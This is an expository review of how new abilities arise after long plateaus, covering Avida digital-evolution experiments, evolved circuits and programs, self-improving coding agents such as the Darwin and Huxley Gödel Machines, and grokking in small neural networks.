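In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) rewarded digital organisms for computing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. An organism earns nothing for EQU if even one digit is wrong. Only one of the 26 available instructions performs any logic by itself, and a program has to use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to compute EQU. The shortest such program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. Each of the two easiest functions doubled an organism's running speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

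The ancestor could copy itself but could not compute any of the nine functions. Whether its descendants evolved the ability to compute EQU depended on which other functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

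The populations in the last row tried an average of about 21 million different programs each, compared with 12 million where all nine functions earned a reward. If EQU had required only a single lucky mutation, they should have found it more often. But without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU evolved in other populations.

In the population the researchers traced in most detail, the final step to EQU was a single mutation. The resulting program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 27 had arisen since the ancestor, all but one before EQU first worked. Many also served simpler functions. So the enabling changes supplied components of the new ability, unlike those in the citrate case.

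No particular simpler function was indispensable to evolving EQU. The middle row of the table covers 36 environments, each without rewards for a different function or pair of functions, and EQU evolved at least once in every one. An observer therefore could not have relied on any single simpler function as a sign that EQU was coming. The number of simpler functions might have been a better sign, since the immediate parents of the first EQU organisms could perform between four and eight of the eight, with a median of seven. But Lenski and colleagues give these counts only for the 23 successful populations, and many of the other 27 may have evolved just as many simpler functions.

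### Harmful mutations that proved necessary

In the same closely traced population, EQU appeared at step 111 of the lineage, counting only generations in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. At step 110, a mutation had destroyed the ability to compute one of the simplest functions and cut the organism's fitness, its expected rate of reproduction, by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or had followed it by chance, the researchers undid the mutation in the first organism that could compute EQU, and it could no longer do so. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation one step before it was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

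Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested whether such steps matter more generally. In some populations, the software reversed every harmful mutation as soon as it occurred. Populations without this restriction reached higher fitness. Selection usually removes a harmful mutation, but before it does, another mutation may arise that is useful only in combination with the harmful one. Ferguson's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, describes a case from this work in which one harmful mutation raised the number of runs that evolved EQU from 13 out of 20 to all 20. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

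Most harmful mutations never lead to a benefit, so these results don't make harm a useful warning sign. Covert wrote in a blog post about the experiments that it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be lucky.

Population size also affects which route evolution takes. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, evolved populations of 10 to 10,000 digital organisms. The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, and organisms with longer genomes tended to perform more functions. In populations of ten, genomes grew largely through slightly harmful insertions that selection was too weak to remove. This route carried a risk of extinction, and 47 of the 100 populations of ten died out. In populations of 10,000, genomes grew through rare insertions that were immediately useful.

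### A task that requires learning

Evolution can encode EQU permanently in a genome, but no fixed set of responses can perfectly solve the task in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023). An organism follows a path by moving forward, left or right at each point, and it can sense a number that serves as a cue. The cue for forward is always 0, but the cues for left and right are random numbers that differ from one organism to the next. Each organism therefore has to discover and remember during its life which number means which turn, which is a simple form of associative learning. Every path contained a left turn before the first right turn, so the best strategy was to store the first positive number as the cue for left and treat any other positive number as the cue for right.

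A correct move adds a point, and each point raises fitness by 25%. A wrong move subtracts a point and forces the organism to step back before it tries again. An organism can still do fairly well without learning if it always guesses the same direction and corrects itself when the guess is wrong. Of 200 populations, 140 ended up with this error correction. Only 16 ended up with learning, which Ferguson and Ofria defined as handling more than 90% of the path correctly in each of 100 trials.

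### Replaying a lineage step by step

Ferguson and Ofria then replayed four of the 16 successful lineages: the three that reached learning in the fewest steps and the shortest one that passed through error correction. They started 50 replays from every 50th step, and each replay ran only for the time that had remained in the original run. Once they knew roughly where the chance of learning had risen most, they started another 50 replays from every step in that stretch.

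In each lineage, one step raised the share of replays that evolved learning by between 36 and 64 percentage points.

| Lineage | Step with the largest rise | Share of replays that evolved learning | Immediate effect on fitness | Further steps until learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | Rose to 92%, from 20% four steps earlier | None | 53 |
| B | 104 | Rose from 44% to 80% | Helpful | 91 |
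| C | 279 | Rose by 64 points | Harmful | 26 |
| D | 548 | Rose by 50 points | None | 8 |

In lineage C, the mutation at step 279 improved the prospects more than any other but sharply lowered the score. Before it, the program compared the two cues by testing which was smaller, which gave the right answer only half the time. The mutation replaced this with a test of whether two numbers were equal, which works whatever the cues are. The next mutation recovered some of the lost performance, and another at step 285 combined with the equality test to raise fitness far above its earlier level. However, organisms at step 278 could already learn in some trials, so under a looser definition the ability had already appeared and the mutation at step 279 helped refine it.

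Lineage A shows how a population can lose potential. By step 432, its program was storing the cue for a left turn but did not use it. A mutation at that step added a comparison that became important much later, and the share of successful replays rose above 50%. Over the next 50 steps, other mutations dismantled the unused storage, and the share fell to about 20%. Selection does not protect an enabling change that has no present benefit, so later mutations can undo the change before it becomes useful.

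Ferguson and Ofria also tried to detect the potential for learning by examining the programs one or two mutations away from each ancestor. At the key step in lineage D, the number of two-mutation variants that could learn jumped from under 800 to over 100,000. In lineage A, it rose only from 2 to 9, out of about 56 million. Lineage B had none before or after the step, and in lineage C the number of nearby programs that could learn fell. Like the test that put the *citT* mutation into early bacteria, this search can find an ability that is only a few mutations away, but in lineages B and C it would have missed the largest improvement in the odds of evolving learning.

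### Fifty more lineages

The four lineages might have been unusual because they were chosen partly for being short, so Ferguson repeated the experiment on a larger scale with a harder task, in which the path was completely random. Learning evolved in only 50 of 4,000 runs. All 50 lineages had a step at which the chance that learning would evolve rose significantly, by 20 to 88 percentage points, with a median of 38.

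That result is a little weaker than it sounds, because Ferguson chose the largest rise among roughly 50 or more steps in each lineage, and some jumps will seem significant by chance in a search like that. In 32 of the lineages, the largest rise had p ≤ 0.001, which remains roughly significant after correcting for 50 comparisons. Large single-step rises are therefore common in this system, though perhaps not universal.

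Harmful steps like the one in lineage C were rare. The key step had no significant effect on fitness in 28 of the 50 lineages, increased it in 21, and reduced it in one, by less than 1%. In 43 lineages, it left the organism's general type of behaviour unchanged. Ferguson had expected these steps to be mostly harmful or neutral, and found no sign that would have identified them as they happened.

Ferguson also replayed ten runs that never evolved learning. In seven of them, the chance of evolving it never rose above 6%, but in one it reached 46% at some point before the run lost that potential.

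The jumps are much larger than any in the citrate replays. One likely reason is that an Avida program of 100 instructions has only about 9,000 possible single mutations, while *E. coli* has more than 13 million. Once an enabling change has occurred, a digital population will find a particular next mutation much sooner than a bacterial one will.

### How one gain can make the next more likely

All these replays began with copies of a single genome, so they could not reveal enabling conditions that depend on the population as a whole. Ferguson, Ofria and Bohm (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, replayed entire populations to study one such condition, adaptive momentum. It affects how populations cross a fitness valley, a series of changes that are harmful until the last one brings a large benefit.

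In a simplified model, each organism is a single whole number, and 512 organisms sit in a line, where each competes only with its neighbours. Every sixth number is a peak with ten times the fitness of the peak before it. The five numbers between peaks form a valley, and each step into it lowers fitness by roughly a tenth. In a settled population, selection tends to remove organisms that enter the valley, because their neighbours on the peak are fitter. But while a fitter type is spreading, organisms at the edge of its territory also compete with the old type. One of them can be five steps into the next valley and still be more than five times as fit as the old type, an advantage that lasts until the old type has gone.

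Of 500,000 runs that began with a uniform population, 6,485, or 1.3%, crossed a valley within 5,000 generations. Of those, 902 crossed the next valley within another 5,000 generations, compared with about 84 expected at the original rate. Half of these second crossings happened within about 400 generations. In replays, the chance of crossing was about 17% at the start of a spread and about 0.2% in a settled population.

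The same model produces both kinds of plateau described at the start of this reference. In one settled population, the chance of crossing stayed near 0.2% for 143 generations and reached 15% only in the last four generations before the crossing, which largely fits the rare-event explanation. During a spread, each mutation at the leading edge raised or lowered the chance of crossing, so recent history affected it throughout.

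When the researchers shuffled the positions of the same organisms, most of the advantage disappeared, so a complete list of the population's genomes would not have revealed it. Replays from the most common genome would also have missed it, because that genome was always on a peak. Ferguson and colleagues caution that the earlier learning replays, though valid, probably missed important intermediate types and population effects. They made the peaks very unequal to bring out the effect, so it may be much smaller elsewhere. In this model, at least, a forecaster should raise the estimated chance of another gain just after one occurs, and lower it again as the new type takes over.

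### Fitness ceilings that did not hold

A simpler way to judge potential is to fit a curve to past scores and extend it. Wiser, Dolson and colleagues (2018), in *The Boundedness Illusion*, tested this on ten Avida populations that evolved for 200,000 generations in an environment with rewards for 77 logic functions. They fitted two formulas to fitness w, on a logarithmic scale, as a function of time t:

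w = at / (t + b) + 1

w = (bt + 1)ᵃ

Growth slows under both formulas, but only the upper one has a ceiling. The upper formula fitted better in all ten populations, by margins far beyond the usual threshold for very strong evidence. Those margins overstate the evidence, because each fit used about 10,000 closely spaced measurements from a single run, and such measurements are far from independent.

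Wiser and colleagues then took the most common organism from each population and let it evolve for another 200,000 generations in ten separate runs. Seventeen of the 100 runs, from five of the ten populations, passed the predicted ceiling. For five populations, even the formula with a ceiling had predicted too much progress. The ceilings were therefore fairly good forecasts for the next 200,000 generations, but at least half were not true limits on what the populations could achieve.

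Plateaus in this environment are misleading because a new function can immediately double an organism's fitness or increase it far more. One population hardly changed for more than 100,000 generations. Soon after the point where the researchers had fitted the curves, one of its continuations became more than a million times fitter in a few quick jumps. If those jumps had come slightly earlier, the fitted curve would have looked quite different.

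Two of the populations had almost the same predicted ceiling, 48.0 and 48.5 on a scale where each unit is a doubling of fitness. None of the ten continuations from one population passed its ceiling, and the best reached 45.2. Six of the ten continuations from the other population passed its ceiling, and the best reached 73.0. This difference could not be predicted from the fitted ceilings and appeared only in the continuations, which were in effect a small replay experiment.

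A program that improves rapidly on one measure can have poor prospects on another. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) searched a billion random programs and found 75 that could copy themselves. Nearly all belonged to one of two classes, which used different copying methods. The class whose copying improved more through evolution was worse at acquiring new logic functions. Choosing a starting program by its improvement in copying would have tended to favor one with less potential for logic.

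## Evolved programs and self-modifying coding agents

Engineers also use evolution to find programs. In an evolutionary search, a computer repeatedly scores a population of candidate programs and makes slightly altered copies of the better ones, until one solves the problem or time runs out. The best score often stays the same for many generations and then rises suddenly.

### Why scores stand still while programs change

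One explanation of such plateaus is that the population is stuck on a local peak until a rare mutant crosses a fitness valley. In the late 1990s, Erik van Nimwegen, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell developed another, the theory of epochal evolution. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) starts from the fact that many mutations are neutral, meaning they leave the score unchanged. Programs with the same score therefore form large neutral networks, which a population can cross one mutation at a time without lowering its score. During a plateau, the population drifts through its network until a mutation takes one program into a network with a higher score.

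The worked example uses strings of 30 binary digits, divided into three blocks of ten. A string earns one point for each block that contains only ones. Of the roughly one billion possible strings, about 3.1 million score 1, only 3,069 score 2, and a single string scores 3. In a population of 250 strings, where each digit had a 0.5% chance of changing each time a string was copied, the best score rose to 1 around generation 20, to 2 around generation 60 and to 3 around generation 170.

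Two strings that both score 2 can differ greatly in how likely a copy is to complete the unfinished block. The probability is about 1 in 200 if the block already has nine ones, but about 1 in 330 billion if it has only five.

Later mutations can easily remove a ninth one again, so the population doesn't necessarily get steadily closer to the gain. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen assume in their calculations that the digits in unfinished blocks are effectively random throughout the plateau. On that assumption, the chance of success fluctuates between generations but has no upward trend. The plateau then fits the rare-event explanation, even though the strings keep changing.

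Neutral change can also have a direction. When both neutral and harmful mutations are possible, and mutations are infrequent, a population drifts towards the programs with the most neutral neighbours, a result that *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* attributes to van Nimwegen and colleagues. Those programs tolerate mutations better, but they are not necessarily near an exit. Taking one exit can also close off a better one. In a more general version of Crutchfield and van Nimwegen's model, a block can have two correct settings, each leading to a different series of further improvements, and a population that has taken one route rarely returns to take the other.

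### Two circuits with the same score

Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026), in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, compared two starting points that had the same score but different prospects. They evolved simulated circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. Each circuit had two inputs and one output, and its score was the share of the four possible input pairs it answered correctly. The circuits began by computing NAND and had to evolve AND, which gives the opposite output for every input pair, so they all started with a score of zero. Each mutation moved one end of a randomly chosen connection.

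In the first design, the output came from a single gate and the other gates did nothing, so only three connections affected the result. In the second, every connection lay on a path to the output. The average number of mutations needed to evolve AND grew almost in proportion to the number of gates in the first design but stayed roughly constant in the second. For circuits of 100 gates, the fitted curves give about 800 mutations for the first design and about 40 for the second.

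In this explanation, the chance that a mutation improves the population is the product of three probabilities: that the mutation changes a connection that affects the output, that the change improves the score, and that the improved circuit then takes over the population. The two designs differ mainly in the first probability. With 100 gates, a mutation changes a connection that affects the output 1.5% of the time in the first design and always in the second. Anyone who inspected the wiring could therefore have seen which circuit was more likely to improve, even though their scores were identical.

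The experiment does not show that such prospects build up during a plateau, because the researchers constructed both designs themselves. Most mutations in the first design were neutral, but in the main simulations a neutral mutation had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading through the population of 10,000. The typical circuit hardly changed before a useful mutation arose. A large number of neutral mutations therefore does not show that enabling changes are accumulating. Farheen and colleagues note that the time needed to cross neutral regions may matter more where no single mutation brings an improvement.

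### Replays from every generation

Ferguson and Lalejini used replays to look for such accumulation directly. They evolved programs to classify a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Each population had 500 programs and evolved for 200 generations. A program's score was the share of 100 test cases it passed. To count as a solution, it also had to pass 1,000 further cases not used during evolution.

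Of 1,000 populations, three produced a solution, while 529 peaked at a score of 75%. Ferguson and Lalejini reran the three successful populations with their original seeds, saved every generation, and started 100 replays from each one.

| Population | Largest rise in the share of successful replays | Best score at that point | First solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generation 39, from 1% to 40% | Stayed at 75% | Generation 75 |
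| B | Generation 93, from 5% to 62% | Rose from 75% to 76% | Generation 120 |
| C | Around generation 170 | Rose from 99% to 100% | Around generation 170 |

In population A, the best score jumped from 48% to 75% at generation 28, with little effect on the replays' chance of success, which jumped eleven generations later. By generation 57, nearly every replay succeeded, 18 generations before the original population found its solution.

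The cause of the jump at generation 39 is unknown. The main line of descent had no mutation then, so the change was probably elsewhere in the population, perhaps in which programs survived or how many copies they had. In population B, the main line acquired two mutations at the critical generation. Ferguson and Lalejini suggested engineered replays to separate the two mutations' effects but did not run them.

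In population B the score moved by only one point, too little to be a reliable sign. Population C also passed 75%, but its chance of success did not increase when it did. Its largest rise came with the solution itself, so there was no advance warning.

The chance of success in population C also fell substantially along the way. Some of that fall may come from the experiment's design, because all replays ended at generation 200 and those that started later had less time to find a solution.

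### What replays cannot do

Replays can't help experimenters decide which population to continue, because measuring a population's prospects takes longer than letting it finish. The three successful populations required nearly 37,000 replays, compared with 1,000 runs in the original experiment. Replaying only widely spaced generations saves computation but can miss a brief rise in a population's prospects. Experimenters can also save storage by keeping only a few programs from each generation, but this is known to bias the results. Ferguson and Lalejini expect replays to be impractical for any system in which even one run takes a lot of computation.

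Replays are also of little use for studying an ability that has never appeared. If every replay fails, the measured chance of success is zero at every starting point, whether or not the population was getting closer to the ability. Measuring the chance of reaching an easier target instead, such as a higher score, may not help. Ferguson and Lalejini warn that a good chance of a higher score does not necessarily mean a good chance of a full solution.

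It is also not known whether the enabling changes found in one population would help another. Ferguson and Lalejini replayed three successful populations but none of the 529 stuck at 75%, so the experiment cannot show how many of those once had good prospects and then lost them. One of the failed learning runs that Ferguson replayed in Avida had lost good prospects in this way.

### Coding agents that keep their weaker ancestors

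A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Since the agent is made of code, it can edit its own tools, instructions and working methods, and the edited version can then do the same. The designer of such a process needs a way to estimate, while it is still running, which versions have the potential to be worth developing further.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests on two sets of programming problems. In SWE-bench Verified (SWE-bench from here on), an agent must make changes to existing Python projects, while Polyglot covers several programming languages. The language model stayed fixed,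 so any improvement had to come from the code around it.

The process starts with an archive containing one simple agent. At each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked, so the search can return to an old version long after better ones have appeared.

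After 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the full set of Polyglot problems, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. Some changes were simple, such as letting the agent replace a piece of text instead of rewriting a whole file. Others made it try a problem several times and choose the best attempt.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last, the system did worse on both sets of problems.

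This is weaker evidence for enabling changes than the tests on harmful mutations in Avida, because nobody removed the edits made at iterations 4 and 56 to see whether the later gains depended on them. A small dip in score could also be chance, since most agents took at most 60 tests, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points. And an archive lets the search recover from a bad edit by going back to an earlier agent. The comparison without an archive doesn't distinguish this benefit from the value of weaker ancestors.

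A further test shows that an agent with a low score can still gain a lot from better code. Zhang and colleagues put two other language models into the first agent and into the best evolved one, and tested each combination on 200 SWE-bench problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the first agent and 59.5% in the evolved one. That gain was about four times as large as o3-mini's, which started slightly higher at 23.0% and reached 33.0%.

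### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming problems is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption and proposed an alternative in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, first released in October 2025.

They define an agent's potential as the expected score of the best agent in its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, by the end of the search:

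potential(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], where a′ ranges over the clade of a

Here U(a′) is the share of problems that agent a′ can solve. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a program that knew this quantity exactly could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In practice it has to be estimated, and their estimate is the pass rate of the whole clade:

estimate(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

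Suppose an agent passes 4 of its 10 tests, and its two descendants pass 12 of 20 and 18 of 30. The agent's own score is 40%, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) has passed 34 of 60 tests, so the estimate is 57%. An agent that scored higher itself but had weak descendants would rank lower.

The search chooses which agent to develop partly at random, because an estimate based on few tests may be wrong. For each agent, it draws a number from a distribution centred near the clade's pass rate, then develops the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few tests and narrows as they accumulate, so agents with few tests can be chosen even if their estimates aren't the highest. The search also decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test an existing one further, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of problems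 immediately after creating it.

Wang and colleagues checked their estimates against completed searches by calculating the correlation between each agent's estimate and the best score any of its descendants had reached. They did the same with the measures used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and by an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), both of which rely on an agent's own score. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests.

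| Measure of potential | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA (own score) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (own score) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (descendants) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score was therefore a poor predictor of its descendants' performance, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation. The descendants' results did better in every column, but how much better depends considerably on the weighting.

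The estimate uses an agent's descendants to predict how good its descendants will be. To reduce this circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate had to come from the other branches. But agents with high estimates also receive more offspring, which gives them more chances of producing a very good one, so a high estimate partly causes the success it predicts. The same bias should also help the score-based measures in their own searches, so it probably does not explain the whole difference.

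The final scores are less decisive. All the searches had the same budget of 800 tests and started from the same agent for each set of problems. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score rose from 40.0% to 56.7%, two problems more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%, again about two problems apart. The difference in computing time was much larger, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231, but the savings came partly from running more steps in parallel.

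This method avoids the main limit of replays, since the descendants are agents that the search would have produced anyway. But a new agent with no descendants can be judged only by its own score. The method would also be slow to identify an agent whose descendants are accumulating enabling changes without passing more tests, because their pass rate would stay low until the sudden gain. By then, the search might have moved on to other branches.

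### Successors in 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept the descendant-based selection but changed what an agent sees when it edits itself. In the earlier systems, the agent studies one failed attempt at a problem. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, it can also study several of its own attempts at different problems, or an attempt at the same problem by an agent from another branch.

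With the same starting agent and the same number of tests and edits, the new method scored 78.3% on the SWE-bench problems, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot it scored 93.2%, compared with 77.9%. When Liu and colleagues removed one of the two kinds of comparison, the Polyglot score fell to 79.7% or 74.6%, depending on which one. The Polyglot differences are fairly convincing because they are large, but limited resources allowed few independent runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary.

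In this system, the archive itself can hold enabling changes. The system can compare two branches only after both have tried the same problem and at least one has failed. A failed test adds nothing to an agent's score, but it may allow a comparison that leads to a later improvement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage while the archive is small. Examining only the current best agent's code would miss this part of its potential.

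Other groups are looking for earlier signals. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a second agent reviews each attempted Polyglot solution before the full test and evolves along with the coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) scores proposed code edits earlier still, before running them. It also cites a method by Lai and colleagues that, like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, selects agents by pooling their descendants' results.

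*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an agent can have potential its score doesn't show. The researchers split each agent into a part that solves problems and a part that edits the agent, and let the agent rewrite both. They first evolved agents to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and to design reward formulas for training a simulated robot. They then had the agents grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which was an unfamiliar task.

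Zhang and colleagues chose which evolved agents to transfer based on how much each agent's descendants had improved on it, giving less credit to gains that took many steps. The transferred agents scored 0.0 on the new task, the same as an agent that had never evolved. The researchers then let each agent produce new problem-solvers for 50 iterations, but kept the part that did the editing fixed. They repeated this five times for each combination of old and new parts.

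| Parts taken from an evolved agent | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 iterations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| Problem-solving part only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| Editing part only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This works like an engineered replay, and it traces the enabling change to the part that does the editing. Zhang and colleagues think the crucial additions were a record of how each version had performed and a memory of what the agent had learned from earlier edits. They base this on reading the agents' code and did not test the additions by removing them one at a time.

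The initial scores of zero exaggerate the gap in ability. The untrained agents failed to give their answers in the required format, so some of the later gain came from learning how to present an answer. The advantage also shrank when agents could keep improving their editing part on the new task. After 200 iterations, agents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier evolution had given the transferred agents a head start, but the others could acquire what they needed during those iterations.

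## Small neural networks that improve suddenly after long plateaus

Small neural networks trained in the ordinary way, without the trial and selection that improve the agents just described, can also stay at chance for thousands of steps and then master a task quickly. Researchers have explained two such cases in detail. In both, the task is simple enough to work out exactly what the network finally learned and then trace how that developed.

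### A puzzle with no partial credit

In the sparse parity task, each example is a string of n random bits, of which only k matter. The correct answer is whether the number of ones among those k bits is odd or even. The network trains on examples and their answers, with no indication of which bits matter.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits. A guess with two right bits and one wrong one predicts the answer half the time, no better than chance, so a search can't use accuracy as a guide until all three bits are right.

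In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on small versions of the task. With a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, every kind solved it in at least a fifth of the runs. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. In wide networks with one unusual type of unit, the error instead fell steadily from the start, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

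The number of training steps grew roughly as nᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾, or n raised to a power proportional to k. If the power is exactly k, doubling the number of bits multiplies the steps by 8 when k is 3 and by 16 when k is 4. This growth rate is close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of learning methods that includes this kind of training. Training also took far fewer steps than trying every possible set of bits, of which there are about 10¹⁵ when n is 50. On larger versions of the task, however, the number of steps grew faster than nᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾.

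### Progress that the error does not show

None of a million training runs finished almost immediately. Some would have if training simply wandered until it happened to find the right bits, as the rare-event explanation would suggest. Barak and colleagues also ran what was in effect a replay experiment from step zero, restarting training from the same initial weights with new random examples. These runs took similar times, while runs from different initial weights varied widely, so the initial weights mattered much more than which random examples came later.

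Each training step lowers the loss by using the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient can contain information about which bits matter from the start. Suppose there are five bits, written as +1 or −1, and only the first two matter. Take a single unit, which can't solve the task, and start all its weights at 1. In the simplest version of their calculation, the first step raises the weights of the two relevant bits by 0.19 times the learning rate and lowers the other three by 0.06 times the learning rate.

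This difference shrinks in proportion to n⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ᐟ² as n grows, so detecting it above the noise takes roughly nᵏ⁻¹ examples. The signal is present throughout training but has to accumulate over many steps.

To prove that a plateau results, Barak and colleagues used an idealised network. It divides the bits into k equal groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w grows according to

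dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹

Solving this equation for 400 bits in four groups of 100 gives the following course of training.

| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2 | 50.03% |
| 94% | 4 | 50.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 99.5% |

Accuracy stays low because each sum also contains 99 irrelevant bits, which typically add up to about plus or minus 10. They outweigh the relevant bit until its weight is also about 10, and an error in any one of the four sums can make the answer wrong. The relevant bits' weights had already doubled when accuracy had risen by only 0.03 percentage points. These weights also grow much faster near the end, so a hidden quantity can reveal progress earlier than the score does, even if it grows unevenly.

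Under the theorem, when k is 3 or more, the share of training time spent with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger. For an ordinary network, the proof of success requires batches large enough for the right bits to stand out after a single step. The experiments worked even with one example at a time, so the theory covers only some of them. The evidence of hidden progress in ordinary networks comes from measuring the distance between the current and initial weights, which grew during the plateau in a way that differed from training on random labels. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits this work with introducing the term "progress measure" for a quantity measured inside a network that changes before the network's test score does.

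### Memorising first and generalising later

In those experiments the network mostly saw new examples at every step. A network that repeatedly sees the same limited set can memorise the answers long before it learns the rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave that name to cases where the network still learns the rule later, often abruptly.

Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on parts of modular arithmetic tables and tested them on the rest. In modular arithmetic, counting starts again after a fixed number, as on a clock face. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

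In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose between roughly steps 100 and 100,000, which engineers would normally take as a reason to stop training.

The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. In one task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, helped most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments.

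For the operation x³ + xy² + y, Power and colleagues found no generalisation within their limit of 100,000 steps, even when the network trained on 95% of the operation's table. Memorisation followed by a plateau therefore does not guarantee a later gain.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network learns when it groks addition modulo 113. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

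The network places each number on a circle. For a number a, the angle is 2πfa/113, where the frequency f is the number of times the full set of numbers winds around the circle. To add a and b, the network combines their positions using the standard identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the position of a + b. The network then scores every possible answer c by

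cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the right answer. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network never has to subtract 113.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113. With a frequency of 14 alone, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by combining five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

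Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by editing the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This is much stronger evidence than finding circles in the weights, because it shows that the network depends on those frequencies.

### Three phases of training

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far the rotation method had developed at each point in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only those frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well rotation would do without interference from memorised answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. If it rises during training, the network is relying less on memorised answers and more on rotation.

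| Phase | Training steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

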